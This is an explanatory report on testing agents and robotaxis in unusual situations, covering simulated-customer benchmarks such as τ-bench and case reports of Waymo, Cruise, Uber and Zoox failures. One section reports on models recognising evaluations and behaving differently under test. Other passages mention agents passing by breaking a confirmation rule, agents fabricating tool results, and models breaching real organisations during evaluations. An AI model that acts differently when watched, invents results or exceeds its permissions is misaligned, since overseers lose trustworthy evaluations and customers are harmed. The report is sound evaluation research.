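| Hidden goal | You ordered a desk lamp as a present for Thursday. Ask to cancel the order and to have it delivered sooner. You want the lamp by Wednesday, and want to cancel only if that is impossible. Explain this only if the agent asks. | The simulated customer |
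| Database | Order 4417: desk lamp, $38, pending, standard delivery on Friday | The agent, through its tools |
| Rules | The agent may cancel a pending order or upgrade it to next-day delivery for $9. It must get the customer's confirmation first, and it can change an order only once. | The agent |
| Pass criterion | The order is open, with next-day delivery, and the agent's messages contain "$9". | The scoring program |

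A language model plays the customer. It receives the hidden goal and sees the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls. When it ends the conversation, a program checks whether the agent met the pass criterion.

An agent that acts on the first half of the request cancels the order, and the one-change rule prevents it from correcting the mistake. An agent that asks whether the customer would still want the lamp if it came tomorrow learns which change to make. But an agent that upgrades the order without asking and then mentions the fee also passes, although it broke the rule on confirmation and only guessed right. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass their test this way.

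In a similar task of their own, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per order. Her hidden instructions are to choose whichever saves more money and to ask how much each would save. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and mentions both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

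The hidden preference gives the task a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the tasks with low success rates for instructions that were still ambiguous.

### When neither request is possible

Suppose the lamp has already left the warehouse, so the agent can't cancel the order or speed it up. A good agent would say so and explain how to return the lamp. Since this leaves the database unchanged, an agent that does nothing also passes, unless the test requires particular words in the reply. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks.

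A tester can fix this by adding a condition about the conversation, such as "the agent explained that the lamp has been sent". A later version of the benchmark allows such conditions. But if another language model judges whether the agent's explanation was good enough, that model's mistakes affect the score.

People who play the customer often disagree with the scoring program. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench and rate the result. The people rated 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures as successful. Of the conversations it had passed, they rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people may have been wrong in some of these cases, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the wrong order. But the program also puts a correct refusal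 in the same category as a completed order.

Testing the agent is harder when the customer hasn't decided between the two requests, because there is no single correct ending. The agent should explain the choice and leave the order alone until the customer decides, since an extra question takes a few seconds and a cancellation is final. A tester could score this by listing unacceptable endings, such as an order cancelled without confirmation, and accepting the others.

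Few tests leave a contradiction unresolved in this way. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can build a working customer-service agent for a client. The benchmark's documents are all consistent with one another, and the paper lists noticing gaps in the requirements among the parts of the job that the benchmark doesn't measure.

### Succeeding every time

A shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, and one successful test is weak evidence of that. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k trials of the same task. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

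C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The final score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent handles the lamp request correctly in six of eight trials, a success rate of 75%. Of the 70 possible sets of four trials, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

The measure also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. One agent might always succeed at three-quarters of the tasks and always fail the rest, while another has a 75% chance of succeeding at each task. Both average 75%, but pass^4 is 75% for the first agent and 32% for the second. Engineers would know which tasks to withhold from the first agent, but the second might fail at any task.

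In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of trials on the 115 retail tasks and 35% on the 50 airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks, which is the average chance of succeeding at a task in all of eight trials, was about 25%. If all retail tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been fairly reliable on some tasks and poor at others.

Repeated trials vary the wording of the conversation but keep the customer's goal the same, so a high pass^8 does not show how the agent would handle kinds of customers the test leaves out. Eight trials are also very unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Testers need a forecasting method for failures that rare, such as the one Jones and colleagues developed.

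*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose simulated customers have their own simulated phones. The agent has to talk the customer through steps such as turning off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 34% of these tasks, compared with 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks. When the researchers let the agent operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 percentage points, and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rose by 25. Much of the difficulty therefore came from having to guide the customer.

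The current version, τ³-bench, also includes banking tasks. They build on *τ-Knowledge* (2026), in which an agent has to search a collection of documents for the procedures it should follow and the tools it can use. In a recent evaluation, GPT-5.4 averaged 33.3% on banking tasks and 86.7% on airline tasks.

*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of τ-bench, reports that τ-bench still contains tasks that nobody can solve or that have no fixed correct answer, and that its way of combining scores overestimates some models.

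### Customers who don't cooperate

Most simulated customers are patient and give the agent what it needs. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces four less cooperative kinds. The first asks for things the agent's tools can't provide, such as a window seat on a train. The second digresses, and complains if the agent ignores the digression. The third becomes abusive or threatening when the agent fails or takes too long. The fourth writes fragments such as "Book train, 2", or sends unfinished messages.

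The customers still had to tell the agent every fact it needed. A separate language model tracked what the customer had said, and the researchers reran any conversation in which a needed fact was missing. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model succeeded, for two of the five models tested. The booking tasks involve restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains.

| Simulated customer | GPT-4.1-mini, bookings | Qwen3-235B, bookings | GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench | Qwen3-235B, τ-bench |
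|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 92.7 | 77.8 | 45.5 | 41.4 |
| Asks for unavailable services | 89.3 | 62.4 | 41.7 | 36.8 |
| Digresses | 89.3 | 57.3 | 39.5 | 32.3 |
| Impatient | 90.7 | 69.4 | 45.1 | 37.6 |
| Writes fragments | 88.2 | 69.9 | 45.4 | 39.3 |

Digressions reduced the success rate the most, by an average of 29.1% of its original value across the five models and both sets of tasks. Agents that were busy chatting were more likely to fail to make the booking at all.

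The other customers caused different mistakes. When customers asked for unavailable services, some models kept reloading the same tool documentation, while Qwen3-235B more often made up tool results. When customers wrote in fragments, models invented names for tool settings. All five models apologized much more often to impatient customers, and each apology used one of the 30 steps the test allowed. Some failures with impatient customers may therefore be due more to the step limit than to a wrong decision.

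Combining two habits could do more harm than their separate results suggest. In the booking tasks, digressions alone lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate by 3.4 points and fragments alone by 4.5. A customer who did both lowered it by 16.6 points, to 76.1%. Because the combination has an effect of its own, this corner case is also an edge case by Koopman's definition.

Shim and colleagues left out eight τ-bench tasks that should end with the agent handing the customer to a human, because agents handed over difficult customers too often. This made the scores easier to interpret, but handing over may be the best response to some difficult customers, and the test counts it as a failure.

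The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the simulated customers that a particular agent handles worst. A language model reads the agent's conversations, identifies a weakness and rewrites the customer's personality to exploit it. The search keeps the new personality if the agent does worse and the customer still pursues the assigned goal. The researchers then test the agent on tasks that the search didn't use.

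With these customers, GPT-5.4's average success rate in the telephone tasks fell from 81.5% to 56.2%. The share of tasks it completed in all three trials fell from 70.4% to 35.2%. Its average score fell in all 12 sets of tasks, by 5.8 to 33.7 points. The weaknesses differ between models. On mathematics problems, GPT-5.4's score fell by 33.7 points with the customer found for it, while GLM-5.2's fell by only 0.8 points with the customer found for that model.

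This search resembles adaptive stress testing, except that it doesn't reward likely behaviour, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what an agent would meet on an average day. Xie and colleagues did find that their simulated customers behaved more like people than the default ones did. That supports the simulated customers' realism, but it doesn't show how many real customers behave this way for a whole conversation.

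Developers can also train agents on difficult customers. Shim and colleagues trained a small model only on cooperative conversations, and it succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. When they added all four kinds of difficult customer to the training data, success with customers who asked for unavailable services rose to 85.7%. As with cars retrained on generated crashes, the test used the same kinds of difficulty as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds.

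### Simulated customers compared with people

Zhou and colleagues had people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. A person might open with "Hi, I need help with a return", while a simulated customer gives a full name, an email address and an order number at once. Short messages made up 29.0% of the people's turns but 1.0% of the turns GPT-4o wrote as a customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for the people. When something went wrong, people complained more directly, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach.

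The differences between simulated users and people vary by setting. In a visual task described in *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users talked to the assistant much more often than people, who mostly worked in silence. Testers therefore can't assume that a simulated user that resembles people in a shop will resemble them elsewhere.

*Lost in Simulation* compares groups of people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 participants, each of whom played the customer in four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To select the 18 tasks, the researchers first ran every task five times with a simulated customer, then chose three at each level of success, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5.

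Because of how these tasks were chosen, the agent's success rate averaged 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with US participants. The differences were much larger when tasks were grouped by how often the agent had succeeded with simulated customers. On tasks where it had never succeeded with them, it succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

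Part of that difference is probably chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of scoring 0 out of 5, so some of the apparently impossible tasks would have gone better if rerun with the same simulated customer. The figures are also sensitive to which tasks the researchers picked, because there were only three at each level.

The differences between groups are harder to explain this way, since everyone drew from the same set of tasks. The table gives results for participants aged 18 to 34. The last column is the average difference across the six levels, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with people and with simulated customers.

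| Group | Agent's success (%) | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0 | 18.9 |

Simulated customers substituted least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants. Differences in the agent's success rate between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English was, and it grew with age. Among people over 55, the agent's success rate was 52.1% with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with African American Vernacular English speakers, although the second group had only 22 participants.

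Conversations with people and with simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failures of each kind. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone and 24.5% to the agent alone. For the failures with simulated customers, the figures were 40.0% and 48.9%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might work on the agent's accuracy and neglect its ability to recover from a customer's misunderstanding.

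The participants in both studies were also acting from a script about someone else's order, so some of their mistakes may have come from misreading it. A person who wants their own lamp by Wednesday is less likely to forget about it, but may be more upset. The studies show that language models and people play the same part differently, and real customers may behave differently from both.

Other checks of simulated users are more favourable. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a manual review of 312 simulated replies that found only 4 (1.3%) wrong. Even at that rate, a ten-reply conversation would have about a 12% chance of containing an error, if errors are independent. The reviewers also judged whether a person would plausibly give each reply. Simulated users can pass that check on every reply and still be, as a group, far too polite and too similar to one another.

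### Why a helpful model plays a confused person badly

Developers train language models to give clear, complete and polite answers, unlike those of a confused customer. The customer in the lamp example has to hold back the real reason for the request until the agent asks. A model trained to be helpful will tend to explain everything in its first message, so the agent doesn't have to deal with the contradiction.

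Another problem is that the model's instructions state the goal plainly, whereas a confused person may not know what they want or may believe something false. The model can imitate the language of uncertainty, but this doesn't reproduce the false belief. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in twice as many turns as people did, even when its instructions were unambiguous. A customer who says "I think I might want to return this, if that's okay" is only being polite, and the agent can process the return.

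Telling the model to behave more like a person doesn't reliably help. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They also tested four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people or users. Agents did worse with these models than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the script. For example, one model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

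If the model does act confused, it may lose track of the task. Xie and colleagues audited 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a variant of τ-bench that gives simulated customers traits such as impatience. In 244 of them (28.0%), the simulated customer made an error serious enough to spoil the test. Such an error may cause a false alarm, in which the agent fails because the customer asked for the wrong thing.

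Testers often rerun a conversation when the simulated user makes a mistake. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, reruns a conversation if the simulated caller hangs up too early or leaves out information the agent needs. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a test of agents that search medical records, omitted details caused 41.8% of the reruns and premature endings caused 19.5%. Rerunning is fair to the agent, because nobody could complete the task without the missing facts. But real users also end conversations early and leave things out, so the reruns remove some of the behaviour that makes real users difficult.

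Another approach is to give the simulated person a reason to be confused. In τ²-bench, the customer's simulated phone determines what the customer sees, so the model playing the customer doesn't have to make up the phone's condition. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 16% of the telephone conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline, where the customer had only written instructions. The errors spoiled the task in 6%, 12% and 13% of conversations respectively. A tester could adapt this to the lamp order by giving the customer an app that wrongly shows delivery next month. The simulated customer would then have a false belief to act on, and the agent would have to find its source.

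Automatic checks of simulated users aren't yet a good substitute for comparing them with people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tests such checks on conversations with deliberately introduced faults. The better conversation got the better combined score in 48% to 71% of pairs, depending on the fault, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Tools that a language model makes up

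A tool can also cause an unusual situation. A cancellation might succeed while the refund fails, or two systems might report different addresses. To test such cases with ordinary software, someone has to program the fault first.

ToolEmu, a 2023 system described by Yao and colleagues, avoids this step by using a language model to emulate the tools. When the agent tries to cancel the lamp order, the model writes what a cancellation program might return, for example that the courier has accepted the recall but the payment company has rejected the refund. ToolEmu is meant to expose safety risks when agents misuse tools, and no real money is lost if the agent responds by refunding the lamp five times.

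A language model that simulates a tool may invent replies that the real tool could not return. It might report that an order is cancelled and, three steps later, that the same order is out for delivery. If the agent then makes a mistake, engineers have to decide whether the real tool could have returned those replies, just as they have to decide whether a simulated crash could really happen.

Later tests mostly use tools that run as ordinary programs. In τ-bench, the same action on the same database always has the same effect. Barres and colleagues had a language model write the tools, an invented database and a set of checks beforehand, then corrected the code by hand until it passed. *AgentMercury* (2026) has agents generate business environments whose results a program can verify. In these systems, the language model generates the environment before the test, so people or programs can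 check it for contradictions first.

Such tools return only the faults that a person or a model put into the code, but testers can combine those faults. For the telephone tasks, Barres and colleagues wrote 15 groups of simple problems, such as airplane mode being on. They generated 2,285 tasks by choosing at most one problem from each group, and used 114 of them. The success rate fell as tasks combined more problems and became corner cases, and it was close to zero for tasks that required more than seven actions.

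### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Edge cases are especially likely to reveal the test because they can look like something a tester would write, such as a request to cancel an order for a lamp and also deliver it sooner. A customer who is always polite and gives an order number in the first message is another clue.

Language models contain information that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. For every model, the classifier at its best scored a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the models act on the difference, and the classifier may have picked up a difference in style between the two sets of prompts.

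Other evidence is mixed. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its values and often identified their exact purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

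A model may recognise a test without saying so, which makes its statements an imperfect guide. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity directly. In one experiment in the same review, they did this to a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved during a test as it did with real users. Most testers of commercial agents can't do this because they have no access to the model's internals. But they can run several versions of the lamp request, some tidy and some full of ordinary clutter, and check whether the agent is more careful in the tidy ones.

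Testing on live systems would remove many of these clues, but it can harm outsiders. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

### Reusing real conversations

Testers can also start from recorded conversations with real customers, after removing names and other identifying details. Real customers contradict themselves without being told to, and the wording of these conversations has fewer signs that it is a test. But as with log replay in driving, the recorded customer can't respond to anything the new agent does differently.

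In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) try to keep a recorded person's manner while letting the conversation change. Their program converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers representing how the person behaved and wrote. A second program turns the numbers into instructions that a language model follows while attempting the same task with the agent. They trained the system on about 170,000 conversations, including public collections of people's exchanges with chatbots, and tested it on 483 recordings from the study in which people replaced τ-bench's simulated customers.

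The researchers measured whether the agent succeeded and failed in the same cases with a simulated customer as with the original person, and whether the simulated customer's messages looked human. The methods that produced the most natural messages were not always the best at reproducing the outcomes. The researchers' own method matched the success rates and kinds of failure more closely than other persona-based methods, and its simulated customers made fewer errors.

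Some of that agreement may come from the recording itself. The program reads the whole conversation, including how it ended. Kantharuban and Mueller say their training reduces how much information about the task and outcome gets into the numbers, but isn't guaranteed to remove it all. A simulated customer might therefore reproduce a failure partly because the numbers contain traces of it. The people in the 483 recordings were playing a part, so the recordings don't show how well the method reproduces customers with real orders.

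Removing identifying details can spoil the cases testers most want. If the customer's problem arose because two people with the same name live at the same address, replacing the name and address removes the problem. A very unusual story may also identify someone even without a name, so a careful company would leave it out.

Recorded conversations also come only from people who used the earlier agent. A customer who gave up after one confusing reply left a single message, and one who phoned the shop instead left none. Testers who want to know how a new agent would treat these people have to recruit them or guess how they would behave.

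## Case reports of unusual situations that defeated deployed vehicles

Some unusual situations become known only when a deployed vehicle fails in one. Case reports describe real events, so their realism isn't in question as a simulator's would be. They can't show how often such failures occur, since nobody files a report when a car handles a strange situation well. But we can use them to ask whether the developers could have foreseen the situation, whether they had tested it, whether a simulator could have reproduced it, and whether the fix worked.

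Public documents rarely contain the answer to the question about testing. US recall reports have fields for the defect, its cause and the remedy, but none for the tests the company ran before releasing the software. The table therefore covers only the other three questions. The answers on foresight and simulation are judgements based on public information.

| Case | Foreseeable? | Reproducible in simulation? | Did the fix hold? |
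|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018: woman walking a bicycle across a road | Yes | Yes | Unknown; Uber sold the project in 2020 |
| Cruise, 2023: injured pedestrian under the car | Partly | Only with a detailed model of the collision | Unknown; driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo, 2023: pickup towed backwards | Hardly | Yes, once someone had thought of it | Unknown |
| Waymo, 2025–26: stopped school buses | Yes | Yes, if the test included remote staff | Failures continued |
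| Waymo, 2026: closed freeway lanes | Yes | Mostly | Incidents recurred |
| Waymo, 2026: police officer hidden by traffic | Yes | Yes | Too early to know |
| Waymo, 2026: flooded road | Yes | Appearance yes, depth less easily | Unknown |
| Zoox, 2026: smoke at a fire | Yes | With difficulty | Unknown |

### Losing track of a person

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. When it recognised the danger, a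 rule meant to prevent needless hard braking delayed its response by a second. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone.

People cross roads between junctions every day, but the situation was new to the software. Simulation could have reproduced it. Uber later ran a revised version of the software on the recorded sensor data, and it began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

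On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and, as designed, pulled the car over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the right response to many minor crashes. To find this failure in simulation, testers would have had to model what the sensors register when a person is under the car.

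Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's now does, would have 2 to 20 such collisions a year.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a related weakness in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A Zoox car that was stopped or barely moving might no longer detect a person lying right beside it when it drove off.

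AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) relays Waymo's account of a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November.

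In all four cases, the software detected a person the car needed to account for, then lost or discarded that information. Testers could build a family of scenarios from this failure without inventing strange objects. They could have a passing van hide an officer, a child or an animal for two seconds, then check whether the car drives as if they were still there.

### A pickup facing the wrong way

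In Phoenix in December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said that its software had mispredicted the pickup's movement because the pickup wasn't facing the way it was traveling. The software relied on a faulty assumption about how things move, as Volvo's system did with kangaroos. Waymo recalled the software on 444 cars in February 2024, after it had updated them.

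Few experts would have listed this pickup as a hazard. A search program could have found the failure if testers had let it vary the angle between a tow truck and its load, but they would have had little reason to. The second crash also shows a weakness of fleets, since the cars shared a mistaken assumption and the first crash didn't prevent the second.

### School buses and a faulty update

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so any developer could have foreseen this situation. In Atlanta in 2025, a Waymo car stopped at first. According to NHTSA (2025), it then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off on the other side.

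Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the failure to a software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025. The release changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this failure before. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the feature made it drive on.

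Simulation is well suited to this kind of fault because the fault lies in the car's decisions, not in how the bus looks to its sensors. Testers could have run the old and new releases through the same simulated encounters and looked for cases where only the new one drove on, much as Lee and colleagues compared two collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether it did this before the release.

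A small test could easily have missed the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations from the roughly nine weeks in which the faulty release was in wide use. Its safety chief has said that the cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week, there was about one citation for every 1,500 encounters. Even if the real failure rate was five times the citation rate, a test with 100 encounters would have had about a 70% chance of finding no failures.

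Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025, but Education Week (2026) reports that illegal passes of school buses in Austin continued after the December recall. One of them had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

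A simulator that tested only the driving software, and supplied the correct answer to its question, would have recorded a pass. To reproduce this failure, testers would have to include the remote staff in the system under test and measure how often they answer wrongly. The car did recognise that it needed help, which Koopman suggests is a car's weak point.

The school district's failed attempt to help train the cars, which Koopman cites, is harder to assess because neither Waymo's filing nor the NTSB's preliminary account mentions it. Any recordings the developers made of buses with their lights and stop arms working could have improved recognition, but they would not have corrected an assistant's mistake.

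On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review, covering 2,895 cars, of whether the fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny (2026), a blog whose writers read the filing, notes that the total number of incidents is not public and that opening a review is not a finding of fault.

The word "most" is hard to interpret without the total. NHTSA's statement shows that failures continued after the fix, but the fix could still have lowered the rate per encounter. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix was longer and the fleet was growing, so even a lower rate could have produced most of the incidents.

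Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time and citations miss some failures. For example, the first known event, on 22 September 2025, didn't lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

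### Closed lanes that Waymo had to fix again

Construction zones are one of the 11 categories in Waymo's collection of unusual scenes, so the company knew they could be difficult. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* (2026) reports that Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks in spring 2026. In the first case, in Phoenix in early April, a car drove past a sign closing a freeway ramp. Others occurred in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, after Waymo had restricted its freeway driving.

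In June, Dent (2026) reported that Waymo had recalled over 3,800 robotaxis because they might drive onto closed freeways. AutoSpies counts eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. One car tried to get around a rolling police roadblock and briefly drove on the shoulder.

California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped driving on freeways throughout the US. Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November. It attributes the closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances, says that none caused a collision or injury, and says it is still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

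Roadworks are common, unlike rolling roadblocks. The first fix could have worked for the closures it was designed for, if the incidents of October and November had different causes from those of the spring, but it didn't solve the general problem of recognising that a lane is closed. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents further incidents there by removing freeways from the operational design domain.

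### Flooded roads and smoke

In late April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Head Topics, the software had detected that the water might be too deep, and the car slowed but didn't stop.

Waymo's 2025 collection of unusual scenes already included flooded roads, and in February 2026 the company demonstrated a generated scene of a cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Neither shows whether Waymo had tested how its cars respond to deep water. Muddy water can look much the same whether it is ten centimetres deep or a metre, so a tester would have to give the simulated flood a depth, model how that depth affects a car, and write a pass criterion specifying when the car must stop.

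Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas while it worked on a fix. This protects passengers from flooding on those roads, but water can also collect on roads that nobody considered at risk.

Zoox reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that one of its empty cars entered a fire scene on 20 June 2026. Heavy smoke obscured the scene, and nobody had yet marked it off with cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, after which firefighters placed cones.

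Smoke is harder to simulate than a solid object because it drifts, changes density and scatters laser light. Developers also can't make a car stop for every cloud without causing needless braking. Zoox left the field for the cause blank, so it is unknown whether such a trade-off caused the failure.

Zoox found no other event like it, updated its software on 15 July and recalled 105 cars. Two weeks after the update, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. One event in the 12 weeks between the release of the affected software and the update would become about two a week in a fleet of 2,500, if nothing else changed. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, and the true rate could be about 40 times lower or nearly 6 times higher. Even so, finding only one event in such a small fleet is less reassuring when the company is about to expand.

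### Many cars in the same situation at once

During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars stalled at them. Head Topics reports that the stalled cars blocked streets and delayed one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. A test of a single car would miss some of the worst of these problems.

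Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars each need an answer from remote staff after every minute of driving, and the staff can give 80 answers a minute. Each car then gets an answer only once every ten minutes, so it spends nine of every ten minutes stopped at a dark junction. A single car tested at the same junction would get its answer in seconds and pass the test. The stopped cars also block the road for one another.

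On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars in San Francisco encountered an unusually large crowd when more than 100,000 people tried to leave the waterfront after watching the fireworks. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, citing the New York Times, reports that the cars blocked intersections and left some people stuck behind them for more than three hours. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of them caught fire.

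The city announces its fireworks in advance, and power cuts are familiar too. The company needed to foresee how many cars would be in the area and how they would affect traffic and its remote staff. Encounters clustered during these events, as Koopman, Kane and Black warn they do at Halloween or in a blizzard, but the cars also got in one another's way.

Testers could reproduce some of this by running hundreds of copies of the driving software in one simulated district, with a limited number of simulated assistants. The images could be fairly crude. The important quantities are how often cars request help, how long an answer takes, and how many stopped cars a street can hold before an ambulance can't get through.

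### The regulator's letter

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about what he called "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. He said cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

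Morrison also called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the term in ISO 21448 for a failure without a malfunction. A company therefore can't defend itself by showing that its software worked as designed.

The letter gave no count of incidents and named no companies, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Local media had reported that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building in late May.

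Morrison is right about emergency scenes as a category, since a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter in cities must pass many of them. A particular scene, such as a fire hidden by smoke before anyone has put out cones, may still be rare, and a company could accurately call it an edge case. That doesn't reduce the company's responsibility, because if the category is common, a car needs a safe response to all of it, including versions its developers haven't seen.

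NHTSA said it would meet the developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. It also invited public comments on how driverless cars should deal with emergency workers. Zoox filed its smoke recall on 16 July. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a bill that would require emergency hotlines, procedures for keeping cars out of certain areas, and enforceable performance standards.

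At the end of July, NHTSA started a three-year, $5 million programme to gather data for national performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that the agency hopes to finish its competency standards before President Trump's term ends.

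The problem persisted into the autumn. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026) describes a video from 14 September in which an empty Waymo car blocks a fire engine trying to turn into a hotel driveway.

### Crashing less often than people

Waymo's crash record over the same years has been good. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years.

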